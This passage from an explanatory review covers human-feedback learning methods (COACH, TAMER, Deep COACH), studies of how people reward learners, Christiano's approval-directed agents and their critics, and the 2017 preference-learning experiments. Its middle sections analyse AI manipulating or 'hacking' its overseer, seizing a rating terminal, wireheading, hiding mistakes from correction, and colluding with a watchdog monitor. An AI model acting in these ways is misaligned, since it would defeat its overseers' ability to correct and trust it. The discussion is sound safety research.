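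The original proof covers the basic update without traces. Shah and colleagues show that traces do no harm if the feedback is exactly the advantage. Later advantages average zero whatever the agent does now, so crediting them to the current action adds noise but no bias. Cruder ratings do not average zero in this way. When the can robot chooses the right door nine times in ten, the two doors have advantages of 0.16 and −1.44, which average zero over many trips. If a trainer instead presses +1 for anything better than usual and −1 for anything worse, the feedback averages 0.8. Wang warns that this sort of feedback can destabilise learning when the agent uses traces, and recommends giving trainers separate buttons for short and long traces.

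Shah and colleagues also object that COACH ignores the discount factor. In their example, an agent can go left for a total of about 14 points, most of them late, or right for about 10 points straight away. Going right is better when the discount factor is below 0.6, but if the trainer gives the points as feedback, COACH behaves as if the discount factor were 1 and learns to go left. Their variant, E-COACH, gives less weight to feedback that comes later in an episode. They prove that it converges when the feedback is the reward itself, the advantage, or a 1 for each correct action and a 0 for each wrong one. The proof for the last case assumes that praise can continue forever, so it does not cover the loops that can arise when reaching the goal ends the praise.

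### Simulated trainers

To test how much the type of feedback matters, MacGlashan and colleagues replaced the human trainer with formulas. The agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid to a goal worth 5 points while avoiding six squares that each subtracted 1 point. They compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values from reward. Q-learning used a discount factor of 0.99. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback type 99 times.

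| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the task only | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without traces; reasonable, but slower than Q-learning, with λ = 0.9 |
| Task points, plus 1 for each correct action | Failed, because it avoided ending the episode | Best | Nearly as good as TAMER |
| The advantage under the agent's current policy | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

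Each method did best with the feedback it was designed for, but only COACH worked with all three types, and it needed eligibility traces to learn from the sparse task points. Wang also varied how often the simulated trainer gave advantage feedback. TAMER failed to converge when it received feedback on fewer than 60% of steps, while COACH performed about equally well from 30% upward.

These results probably exaggerate the weakness of the rival methods. MacGlashan and colleagues used a simplified TAMER that adds each piece of feedback to a running total, whereas Knox and Stone's version corrects a prediction. Q-learning handled advantages well when Shah and colleagues later tested it on a 10-by-10 grid, so its failure may depend on the task. COACH also received exact advantages calculated by a formula, which is better feedback than it will ever get in practice.

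### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues then used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or stay put. The trainer, one of the paper's authors, gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 using buttons on a game controller.

The ordinary +1 and −1 buttons used λ = 0.95, so an action lost half its credit in just under half a second. The +4 button used λ = 0.9999, so an action kept about 70% of its credit after two minutes, which let the trainer reward a whole sequence at once.

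COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes:

- Push–pull: approach a pink ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- Hide: back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- Ball following: go to the ball.
- Alternate: travel back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. The trainer taught the robot to approach each object and turn away from it, using one object at a time, and then put out both.
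- Cylinder navigation: go to the cylinder. The trainer used the ball as a lure to lead the robot there, then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned push–pull, hide and ball following but failed at alternating and cylinder navigation, which the trainer had built up from simpler behaviours. It also tended to forget what it had learned. MacGlashan and colleagues traced this to the way it treats small rewards. They taught it to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses of the reward button, and to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer pressed the button once, it drove off. If TAMER had been predicting 5 for staying and 3 for driving, a reward of 1 would have lowered its prediction for staying, eventually below 3. In COACH, any praise for staying makes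 staying more likely.

The robot experiment shows that COACH can work quickly with a real camera and a skilled trainer. It is weak evidence about novices, because the trainer knew the algorithm and deliberately gave the kind of feedback it was designed for. The convergence proof also does not strictly apply, because three fixed ratings cannot express an exact advantage.

### Deep COACH

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft. They trained a network to compress the images, using the same method as Deep TAMER and 10,000 images from random play.

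Deep COACH makes two other important changes. It stores each piece of feedback with up to ten of the steps that led to it, and trains on random samples from this store. It also uses strong entropy regularisation, which pushes the probabilities of different actions closer together. The agent always takes the most probable action, so when the probabilities are nearly equal, a few key presses are enough to change what it does. Without the regularisation, trainers might see no effect from their feedback and give up.

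Two authors acted as trainers, slowing the game to a fifth of its normal speed so they had time to react. They taught two tasks in a square room, each in 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. In the first, the agent had to walk to a gold block. Over five trials, both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER learned to reach it consistently within a few episodes, while the original COACH often failed even with the same compressed images. In the second, the agent had to keep walking clockwise round the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned to do so in three trials, with occasional lapses. Deep TAMER often stopped, and in some trials it lost the learned behaviour and never recovered it.

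In both tasks, the trainers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved. Arumugam and colleagues present this as a sign of policy-dependent feedback, but the trainers had designed the system around that idea, so their behavior is weak evidence for it.

Deep COACH's store of old feedback, like Deep TAMER's, can contain praise that no longer applies. Arumugam and colleagues correct for changes in how likely the agent is to choose each stored action, but they leave the old rating unchanged. Praise for a half-right action early in training therefore still counts in that action's favor after the agent has learned a better one. They blame the lapses in the second task on updates from this store, but they do not test whether outdated praise was the cause.

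### What people mean by a reward

Psychological studies of trainers support parts of this account. In *Reinforcement learning with human teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal interpret rewards given before an action, like those in the simulated kitchen, as guidance for future actions. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, they add that people change how they teach as they form an idea of how the learner works. COACH accounts for this change in teaching but, like TAMER, credits all feedback to past actions.

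When parents give a child a sticker for using the toilet, they may expect the child to come back for more stickers or to understand that using the toilet was right. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, call the first kind of learner reward-maximising and found a way to tell which kind people have in mind. Trainers who expect a dog to chase rewards should avoid feedback that lets it collect more and more reward by going in circles, while trainers who are only telling the dog which steps are correct have no reason to avoid such feedback.

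*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports this experiment again along with several new ones. In the original, 39 people rated single steps by 24 different dogs that were supposed to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Ratings ran from −1 for a mild shock to +1 for treats. All but three people gave feedback that made the total for at least one loop positive, even by their own account of what a dog would enjoy. One six-step loop through the garden earned an average of 1.20. The result hardly changed when another 80 people used a scale with only physical rewards and punishments or one with only praise and scolding.

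Of the 39 people, 15 mainly rewarded correct steps, but 16 followed a pattern that Ho and colleagues had not predicted. They tended to reward any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. Perhaps these 16 wanted to teach "stay on the path" before "go to the house". Rewards for walking the wrong way are hard to reconcile with a learner that chases treats, but they are also hard to interpret as advantages.

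In other experiments, a single dog improved according to a script. After each day of training, 37 people rated the dog's ability, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with its probability of acting correctly. This is encouraging for COACH, which needs trainers to know roughly how the learner behaves. The participants' ratings of the dog's day-to-day improvement were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

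As the dog improved, people rewarded correct steps less, as COACH assumes, but they did not stop. In a longer version with 41 people, after the dog had performed perfectly for seven days in a row, correct steps before the final one still earned about 0.4 the next day, although their advantage would have been zero. By then the six-step loop no longer earned a reliably positive total, but Ho and colleagues did not test the other possible loops. Trainers' feedback thus seems to lie between a fixed judgement of each action and the advantage. A little extra praise should not matter to COACH when λ is near 0, but with long traces it could still make loops attractive.

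In a final set of experiments, people taught simulated dogs and children that did respond to feedback. Some of these learners maximised reward, while others treated each reward as evidence about what the teacher wanted. Across all the experiments, Ho and colleagues found a strong bias toward using reward as communication. Mott and Solomon (2025) found something similar for punishment. People think that different punishments send different messages, and they expect future behaviour to depend on which message the recipient believes they received. That study did not test whether feedback changes with a learner's skill.

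It is an open question how far any of this applies to experts or to professional raters of AI systems. Most participants in these experiments were online workers who spent a short time on a simple game, and the trainers of the TurtleBot and the Minecraft agent were researchers testing their own systems. Ho and Littman also helped design COACH, so the experiments with virtual dogs do not come from independent groups. A professional rater may be given written guidelines and may judge separate outputs without knowing which version of a system produced them, which would make it hard to notice improvement and reward it. But someone who works with the same system for months might well come to expect more of it, and a rating of 7 out of 10 in the last week would then indicate better performance than a 7 in the first.

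## Approval-directed agents: Christiano's proposal and the objections to it

In December 2014 Paul Christiano published an essay about a machine called Arthur and its human overseer, Hugh. To choose every action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls Arthur an approval-directed agent.

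Christiano's rule is, on paper, almost the same as TAMER's, but with an idealised judge in place of a human trainer. Knox and Stone had practical reasons for considering only the trainer's next judgement, whereas Christiano wanted a machine with no preferred outcome of its own to defend.

Under this rule, Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of every decision. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. The essay, which Arbital reproduces in full, gives several reasons why Hugh might want such an assistant anyway. Since most of his ratings are hypothetical, Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at once and still have free time. The imagined Hugh can also have powerful computers, a staff of helpers and the benefit of hindsight. He can judge in much finer detail than a real person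 could, rating each choice about which line of play to examine next instead of Arthur's final move. If Arthur makes billions of these small choices every second, each as good as Hugh's best thinking, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

### What Christiano hoped to gain

Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that a capable agent with a fixed goal has reason to resist correction. Approval direction is meant to remove that reason. If Hugh orders Arthur to shut down, Arthur predicts that Hugh would rate shutting down higher than carrying on, so he shuts down. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later restatement by Christiano, discusses a machine that could learn more about its user's wishes by taking the user's brain apart. A machine whose goal was to satisfy those wishes might calculate that the knowledge was worth the damage. An approval-directed machine would not need great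 intelligence to avoid this, because it only has to predict that the user would reject the plan.

Christiano also expected such agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Arthur becomes a half-hearted assistant, and Hugh notices and fixes the problem. A machine with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to hide the mistake so that Hugh didn't correct it, whereas Arthur would hide it only if Hugh's ratings favoured hiding it. The argument is persuasive for careless ratings but less so for consistent blind spots, because an agent choosing the best-rated action will tend to find them.

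The proposal was also meant to avoid locking in early decisions. The designers of a goal-directed machine may have to settle in advance how it should treat tiny chances of enormous payoffs, or which theory of rational choice it should follow, and the machine may never correct a wrong answer by itself. Arthur can leave such questions open until a decision depends on them, and then do whatever Hugh would approve of. With Hugh's approval, it can also change its own reasoning or its overseer. However, Arthur still needs some rule for working out which action will earn the best rating. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) examines which theory of rational choice describes such an agent.

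Finally, judging actions should be easier than judging outcomes. An overseer rating a whole future might have to evaluate billions of years of history in societies nobody today would recognise, while an ordinary person may be able to rate a single action by a simple agent. Developers could start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improve the two together, as long as each overseer can recognise a real improvement and approves of it.

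Arbital's *Act based agents* extends the argument to two related designs, machines that imitate what their user would do and machines that learn what the user wants done right now. Christiano calls all three designs "act-based", a name he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, because they serve their user's short-term preferences about the task at hand. Preferences range from the short-term to the long-term. A chess player can want to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game, to bring credit to a research team or to live a fulfilling life. Christiano admits that he doesn't know where on this scale the safety benefits begin or end. He expects a wide margin for error, because even a machine with only the vaguest understanding of people can predict that they would not approve of being killed. If its understanding is roughly right, it will ask questions and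 avoid manipulating its user, who can then correct the remaining errors.

### How to rate a risky crossing

Even an overseer who is never wrong can produce a reckless agent. In Christiano's example, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, but believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has one of 0.01, so Arthur drives, regardless of how many people would die in a collapse.

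Hugh can correct this by rating Arthur on what Arthur knew, giving a crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew it was safe and a low rating if it merely happened to go well. Hugh can also make the ratings reflect the stakes. If a safe crossing earns 1, staying put earns 0.995 and a collapse earns 0, the expected rating for crossing is still 0.99, so Arthur now stays put. Christiano recommends doing both, and notes that this is easier if Hugh can see what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it has considered.

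When the stakes are high, Christiano also wants Hugh to give high ratings when Arthur stops to consult him, even in some cases where Arthur has correctly predicted the answer. Otherwise Arthur would consult Hugh only when it was unsure, and would act without asking when it was confident but wrong.

### Learning approval from examples

To build Arthur, someone has to define Hugh's approval in a form a machine can use. This is easy if the machine can answer questions in plain language. For each action, its developers ask how Hugh would rate it, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. They can replace Hugh with a wiser overseer just by rewording the question.

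A machine that can only learn from labelled examples is a harder case. Here Christiano numbers the time steps and writes approval_T(a) for Hugh's rating of action a at step T. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of all these ratings and of its own observations, and repeats a simple cycle:

1. At step T, it takes the action with the highest expected value of approval_T(a).
2. It records what it observes next.
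3. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any step, including past steps and actions that Arthur didn't take. Arthur updates its model.

Christiano felt less comfortable with this version than with the others and would not have used it where the stakes were high. It is also the version closest to TAMER.

One worry is that there is much less evidence about which actions a particular person would approve of than about what causes what. Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* answers with a thought experiment in which someone who has to please an alien overseer could watch the aliens, infer what they value by inverse reinforcement learning, and help them get it. Arthur can use the same strategy on Hugh, and needs only enough ratings to confirm that Hugh approves of actions that lead to what he wants. This brings inferred goals back into the design, but only as a tool. Arthur can depart from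 an inferred goal if it predicts that Hugh would object to the result of following it.

Another worry is that the agent would manipulate its overseer. AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfect reinforcement learner, would take control of whatever supplies its reward if it could, but Christiano wrote that Arthur would not try to manipulate Hugh's judgements. One reader objected that Arthur looks just like a myopic AIXI, which would still seize the rating terminal if a single action were enough. Christiano replied that an action can affect its own rating by being the action that Hugh rates or by changing how Hugh rates. A myopic reward maximiser takes advantage of both effects, while Arthur uses only the first.

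For example, suppose action X puts Hugh in a good mood, which raises all his ratings by 0.2, but in any given mood he rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. The reward maximiser takes X, because X with the good mood scores 0.1 more than Y without it. Arthur takes Y, because Hugh rates it higher whatever his mood.

A harder case is an argument so powerful that reading it would "hack" Hugh and give him alien values. Arthur can either leave Hugh alone or show him the argument. With some illustrative numbers, the ratings might be:

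| Action | Rating by the normal Hugh | Rating by the hacked Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Hugh alone | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Show him the argument | 0.1 | 1 |

The myopic reward maximiser compares 0.9, the normal Hugh's rating for leaving him alone, with 1, the hacked Hugh's rating for the argument. It shows him the argument. Arthur instead starts from p, its estimate of the probability that Hugh will end up hacked, and uses the same p to evaluate both actions:

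Leave Hugh alone: 0.9(1 − p) + 0.2p

Show him the argument: 0.1(1 − p) + p

With these numbers, showing the argument gets the better score if p is above 0.5. But p is high if Arthur expects to show the argument and low if it expects to leave Hugh alone, so whichever action it expects to take gets the better score, and the expectation fulfils itself. Christiano accepted this and said that it was hard to know which expectation would come true. The essay also describes a version in which an outsider enters false ratings, which Arthur obeys as soon as it expects them. In the worst case, Arthur's obedience gives the outsider the chance to enter them.

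Christiano therefore relied more on two other protections. First, each action should be too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. Second, Hugh's rating of an action should be the one he would give if someone asked him about it instead of letting Arthur carry it out. Hugh would then give his rating before the argument had changed him, so the hacked Hugh's rating would not count. Researchers later built training methods on related ideas, including MONA, the subject of an interview by Filan (2025).

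### What the overseer has to know

In Christiano's restatement, an overseer guiding an AI system needs to know everything the system knows, but nothing more. Suppose a machine has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the machine's evidence and at least as much thought as the machine can give the question. The overseer doesn't need to find out where the diamond actually is.

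A standard result in probability theory explains why. Let G be how good an action really is. If the overseer knows everything that the agent knows, then:

E[overseer's estimate of G, given what the agent knows] = E[G, given what the agent knows]

An agent's best guess at a better-informed judge's opinion is therefore the same as its best guess at the truth. Suppose a machine must choose which of two boxes holds a diamond, and its evidence gives the left-hand box a probability of 70%. It should expect an overseer who has seen the same evidence and more to give that box a probability of 70% on average. This no longer holds if the overseer lacks some of the machine's evidence. An overseer who gives the left-hand box a probability of 40% will rate the right-hand box higher. A machine that predicts this will choose the right-hand box, even though it has good evidence that the diamond is in the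 other one.

A judge can be much cleverer than the agent and still lack evidence. Christiano later illustrated this with an agent that has to draw an original picture but instead copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent needs to look at only one picture, but a judge might have to check every picture in existence to rule out copying. An agent has special knowledge about its actions because it knows how it chose them.

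The obvious remedy is to show the judge how the agent worked. This is easy if the agent looked up the picture while drawing, since its software can record that. It is much harder if the agent memorised the picture during training, because the memory is spread across the numbers that make up its network. Developers could also train the agent to point out suspicious similarities itself. But doing so may lower the rating of its drawing, so the agent would have two conflicting aims, and Christiano thought this would need a new approach to training. He hoped that access to the agent's reasoning would also protect the judge from manipulation, because an action chosen to exploit a person's biases should be much less effective once the person knows why the agent chose it.

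As agents become more capable than people, one person can no longer know everything the agents know. Christiano's answer is bootstrapping, which he described in a second essay in December 2014. While rating one of Arthur's actions, Hugh can ask another copy of Arthur for help. Hugh also oversees that copy, and can call on a further copy to help him do so. The definition repeats without end, but training can begin with an Arthur that has seen few ratings and is little use as an adviser. As Arthur learns, he and Hugh together become a better judge, so the next ratings are better and Arthur learns more from them. Christiano thinks it would be fine if Hugh took days to evaluate a decision that Arthur made in seconds.

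The proposal relies heavily on bootstrapping, which has drawn some of the strongest criticism. Christiano developed it into a training scheme called iterated distillation and amplification, in which a new, faster system learns to match a person working with AI assistants. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) objects that he cannot see any concrete version of the scheme in which all the parts work at once. He writes that when he raised a difficulty, Christiano's replies would answer part of it in a way that seemed to make other difficulties worse.

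### A protocol with a challenger

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a procedure. According to Christiano, programmers could have written it immediately, though it would have performed poorly with the learning algorithms of the time. In the procedure, one learner, A, proposes actions, and another, B, can challenge them.

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases the system carries it out and moves on.
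2. In the remaining 1%, the system asks B whether to challenge the action. If B does not, the system carries it out and B scores 0.
3. If B does, the system holds the action back and alerts a human operator.
4. The operator studies the proposal with the help of as many approval-directed assistants as she likes. These assistants never skip step 2, so every action they propose is open to challenge.
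5. She gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and B a score of +1 or −1 for the decision to challenge it.
6. The system drops the proposal and asks A for a new one.

If the operator sides with B with probability q, a challenge earns B an average of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. B therefore gains by challenging only when the operator is more likely than not to agree, and the operator sees only a small part of the 1% of actions that reach B. The system trains A only on proposals that receive a score, so A learns to choose each action as though the operator were about to review it. Learning from so few scores is a separate problem, which Christiano addressed in an essay on efficient feedback.

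Because the system never carries out a proposal that the operator reviews, A cannot improve its score through the action's effects on the world, but it can still do so through the proposal's effect on the operator. *Abstract approval-direction* concedes that training would favour proposals that distort her judgement merely by being seen, and that some safety researchers consider this a fatal flaw.

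The protocol depends on three hopes, which Christiano calls explicability, efficacy and soundness. Explicability means that AI systems can learn to explain an action almost as well as they can choose it, and that their explanations are rigorous enough for someone to tell right actions from wrong ones. He calls this a tall order, because it is much easier to train a drone on whether it flies well than to have it explain why a particular motor command was the right response to a gust of wind. Efficacy means that the operator, working with her assistants, can evaluate a proposal as though she were as clever as they are. Soundness means that A cannot learn to produce bad proposals that survive all criticism.

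An earlier version of the protocol also had a soundness problem. It passed the output of A and B through a "watchdog", a slightly less intelligent program that filtered what the operator saw. Christiano dropped the watchdog after realising that A and B might find ways to communicate with it, in which case its limited intelligence would guarantee nothing. He remarked that this might be a bad omen. He also separates attacks that the operator can recover from, such as a lie that B exposes, from those that she can't, such as a threat against her or a break-in that makes her computer register approval before B can respond. Developers can run the procedure, see which attacks succeed and fix the weak points, but this doesn't protect against an attack that must not succeed even once.

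Christiano would consider the approach successful if an approval-directed agent could do anything other AI systems can do, in the way its operator wants and without needing many more resources. Critics and defenders still disagree about whether such an agent could compete, because the overseer has to judge in advance what an ordinary reinforcement learner can learn from results.

### How much goal-seeking remains

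Arthur picks the highest-rated action it considers, and a wide enough search may turn up something terrible with a high rating. One reader imagined a computer that describes every possible sequence of actions to a perfect simulation of Hugh, who rates each one by setting a dial. Some descriptions would in effect brainwash him, and those would get the highest ratings. Defenders reply that this can happen if Hugh rates whole sequences, but that one small action leaves much less room for brainwashing. They add that the winning description would affect the simulated Hugh who reads it, and that carrying out the actions need not harm anyone. This is only slightly reassuring, because the agent would still be acting on a meaningless rating. Defenders also accept that a long enough search will find actions that Hugh misjudges, so they want the overseer to be smarter than whatever generates the options.

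The comments that Arbital preserves under the essay on act-based agents show a similar disagreement. Christiano reports Yudkowsky's objection that a machine might learn the general rule "people approve of actions that maximise expected utility", apply it with a slightly wrong notion of utility, and kill its users. Christiano thought this would be a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, so the question is how hard it would be for a machine to notice the error or at least become unsure. Another commenter, Ryan Carey, accepted that actions close to what people normally do may well be safe, but pointed out that an optimiser looks for extremes, where a small error in the model can matter most. Carey's point is more relevant to a powerful optimiser, because it concerns the prediction that comes out highest among a great many, while Christiano's concerns an average one.

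Critics also argue that approval can reintroduce a goal. If the overseer rates each action by how many berries it will eventually bring in, the agent earns approval by acquiring tools, land and power, just like an agent with the goal of collecting berries. Defenders answer that a real overseer who saw the agent seizing land would disapprove, even if the land would bring in more berries. Whether this answer works depends on how people judge actions. If they only predict outcomes and score those, an approval-directed agent indirectly pursues the overseer's goals. But people also rely on rules and habits. Most would refuse to kill one person to save five others with the organs, and few of them would decide this by adding up consequences. To the extent that overseers judge in this way, their approval reflects objections that a count of outcomes leaves out.

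Even if Hugh's ratings are sound, Arthur may pursue goals internally. It has to predict what Hugh would say, which is hard enough to call for planning. Arthur might run a calculation because the result will improve its prediction, which is already goal-directed behavior. Yudkowsky argued more generally that anything able to predict an intelligent being must contain some goal-directed reasoning, which could be as dangerous as the kind the designers wanted to avoid. Christiano agreed with most of this argument but not with its implications for safety research.

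Christiano's solution is to apply the same rule to the machine's internal steps. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly, not because it leads to a better prediction. If Hugh could see Arthur looking for weaknesses in Hugh's judgement, he would rate that step badly, so Arthur would not take it. The rule can't govern every operation, because checking whether Hugh approves of moving a number in memory would itself require moving numbers. At that level the machine just runs its program, as a goal-directed machine does. One reader complained that this only moves Hugh's errors down a level. Christiano replied to a similar complaint that trouble arises only if there is a goal-directed level beneath the lowest approval-directed one. He thought the most important question the essay left open was probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent without such a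 level.

In the original essay, he thought that black-box search, a common way of building AI, would probably fail this test. In this method, developers generate many candidate programs and keep those that behave well, without understanding how they work. Developers would have few ratings to work with and no control over what the winning program was internally trying to do. Humans evolved to spread their genes but often pursue other goals, and the program might similarly behave well in tests for reasons that don't carry over to later use. Christiano later retracted this conclusion in a note, saying that developers could probably make approval-directed agents by black-box search or by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. In a second note, he identified "learning from examples" as the closest match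 to such systems. The retraction made the proposal much more relevant to modern AI, but also tied it to the version he had trusted least.

### Asking the overseer before the overseer changes

Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, explains the appeal of approval-directed agents by comparing them with an older design, the "observation-utility" agent. An ordinary reinforcement learner predicts its future reward, so it can gain by tampering with the source of that reward. This is a form of wireheading, named after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through electrodes. An observation-utility agent avoids this by judging every plan by its current standards. A plan to rewrite its standards so that everything gets full marks would score badly under its current ones.

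The trick stops working if the agent's present standard is how much a human likes the result, because manipulating the human is then a good plan even by that standard. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading. Approval-directed agents apply the trick to the human instead, submitting each action to the person's present judgment. Someone who has not yet been manipulated will usually give "manipulate me" a low rating, like the 0.1 that the normal Hugh gives the argument in the earlier table. But no person can rate every option a machine considers, so the machine has to rely on a learned model of the person, and Demski asks why anyone should trust that model.

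Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, tries to defend this idea separately from iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the training scheme that developed around it. He has never believed that IDA would work very well, but he thinks human pride is an example of approval direction. In his example, Alex is proud of being honest, partly because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. Although the trick might please Hugh later, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it now, and this counts against the plan even if Alex is sure that nobody would ever find out. Byrnes concludes that this mechanism is compatible with powerful general intelligence, because it already exists in some people.

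The example is weaker as evidence that the mechanism is reliable, because Byrnes grants that Alex might go ahead with the trick if other motives outweighed his pride. A commenter also asked what would correct the imagined Hugh if his opinions drifted away from what is actually good. The real trainer's next key press at least updates TAMER's model of the trainer, whereas a person can admire a cartoon character for life without ever getting feedback from it. An imagined overseer also has trouble judging plans that the real one would not understand, such as an experiment in a branch of physics the machine has just invented. Byrnes does not know whether either problem has a solution, and says he has no plan for building such a machine.

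## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences: the 2017 experiments

TAMER and COACH both need a trainer to watch the agent while it learns. That is practical for a 15-minute session, but deep reinforcement learning often takes hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had people compare pairs of short video clips of the agent's behaviour. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained the agent on the model's predicted rewards, so people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Earlier researchers had tried the same basic approach, but only on small problems.

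### Earlier systems that learned from preferences

Someone who wants a swarm of robots to search a field may not know what each robot should do, but can still tell a good attempt from a bad one. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) proposed a learner for such cases in *APRIL*. It shows an expert one complete run at a time, and the expert only has to say whether that run is better than the best one so far.

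APRIL groups similar sensor and motor readings into states and describes each run by the share of time the robot spent in each state. It gives every state a weight and scores a run by the weighted sum of these shares. Many sets of weights will fit the expert's first few answers. To decide what to show next, APRIL averages over these sets and looks for a run that is likely to improve on the current best.

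Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the program sets drug doses over a year to keep both tumour size and drug toxicity low. On both tasks APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to catch up with an inverse reinforcement learning method that had started from an expert's demonstration. A formula supplied the expert's answers in place of a person. Akrour and colleagues also noted that an expert might dislike a run because of a single fragment, and suggested learning from judgements of fragments in future.

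Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, did use comparisons of trajectory fragments. Their method presents two short segments that begin in the same state, and they assumed that the expert prefers the one closer to what some ideal policy would have done. The method then infers which ideal policies are consistent with the answers. On Mountain Car, 50 carefully chosen questions led to better results than 500 random ones, but careful choice made little difference on a bicycle-balancing task. The answers again came from a program, which followed the same rule that the method assumes, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with people. The method also requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

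Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) argued in *Programming by Feedback* that APRIL's long demonstrations made ranking errors more likely, and that Wilson's method required someone to know in advance which starting states were worth asking about. They designed their own system to allow for ranking errors, assuming that a user might misrank two runs of similar quality but never two whose quality differed by more than a certain margin. The system still scored runs with a weighted sum, which is too simple for a task that an agent has to learn from raw images.

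### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and used a second network for the policy. Three processes then run side by side, without waiting for one another:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
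3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers.

The first process makes this agent add up predicted rewards over the long run, whereas a TAMER agent takes the action with the best predicted judgement. Whether adding them up makes sense depends on what the judgements mean, as the can robot showed. A longer online version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* includes the instructions to the paid contractors, which suited a far-sighted learner. Contractors were to choose the clip in which "better things happen", consider only events visible in the clip, and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. A contractor who follows these instructions judges what happened and leaves its later consequences to the learning algorithm.

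The researchers also hid clues about the task. They blacked out the score in the Atari games and stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or a game ended, since an ending often means failure. The agent therefore treated each game as if it never ended. Knox and Stone had made a similar change to their maze for a different reason, to stop far-sighted agents from avoiding the goal.

### From choices to rewards

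A choice between two clips isn't a number, so the researchers needed a rule that connects choices with rewards. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards for all the steps in clip 1 and clip 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are 2 and 1, P is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the sums matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins. The comparisons do not determine the overall level or scale of the rewards, so the researchers rescaled the rewards before passing them to the agent.

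People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The formula makes no allowance for this. If the sums differ by 10, it gives the worse clip about one chance in 22,000, and a single slip could then distort the model badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers favour each clip, so the prediction becomes:

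P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

In the example, 0.73 falls to 0.71. The predicted probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95, however large the difference between the clips. *Programming by Feedback* instead assumes that a large enough difference rules out mistakes.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the actual answers as probable as possible. It does so by minimising a loss, summed over all the comparisons:

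loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P′ + μ₂ log(1 − P′)]

If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and if they chose clip 2, the values are reversed. A tie makes both 0.5, and the system discards pairs that the person couldn't compare. With P′ at 0.71, the loss is about 0.35 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.23 if they chose clip 2. The second answer therefore changes the model more, raising the rewards for steps like those in clip 2 and lowering them for steps like those in clip 1. The person never says which steps made the difference, so the method handles credit assignment within a clip by fitting the model to many overlapping comparisons.

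The researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their predictions. To choose pairs of clips for people to compare, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those for which the three models' predictions varied most. If the models put the chance that a person prefers clip 1 at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the person's answer should be more informative than if all three put it at 0.7. The system requested more comparisons at the start, when the reward models had learned least, and fewer later. In the Atari games, it collected 500 comparisons of random play before training began.

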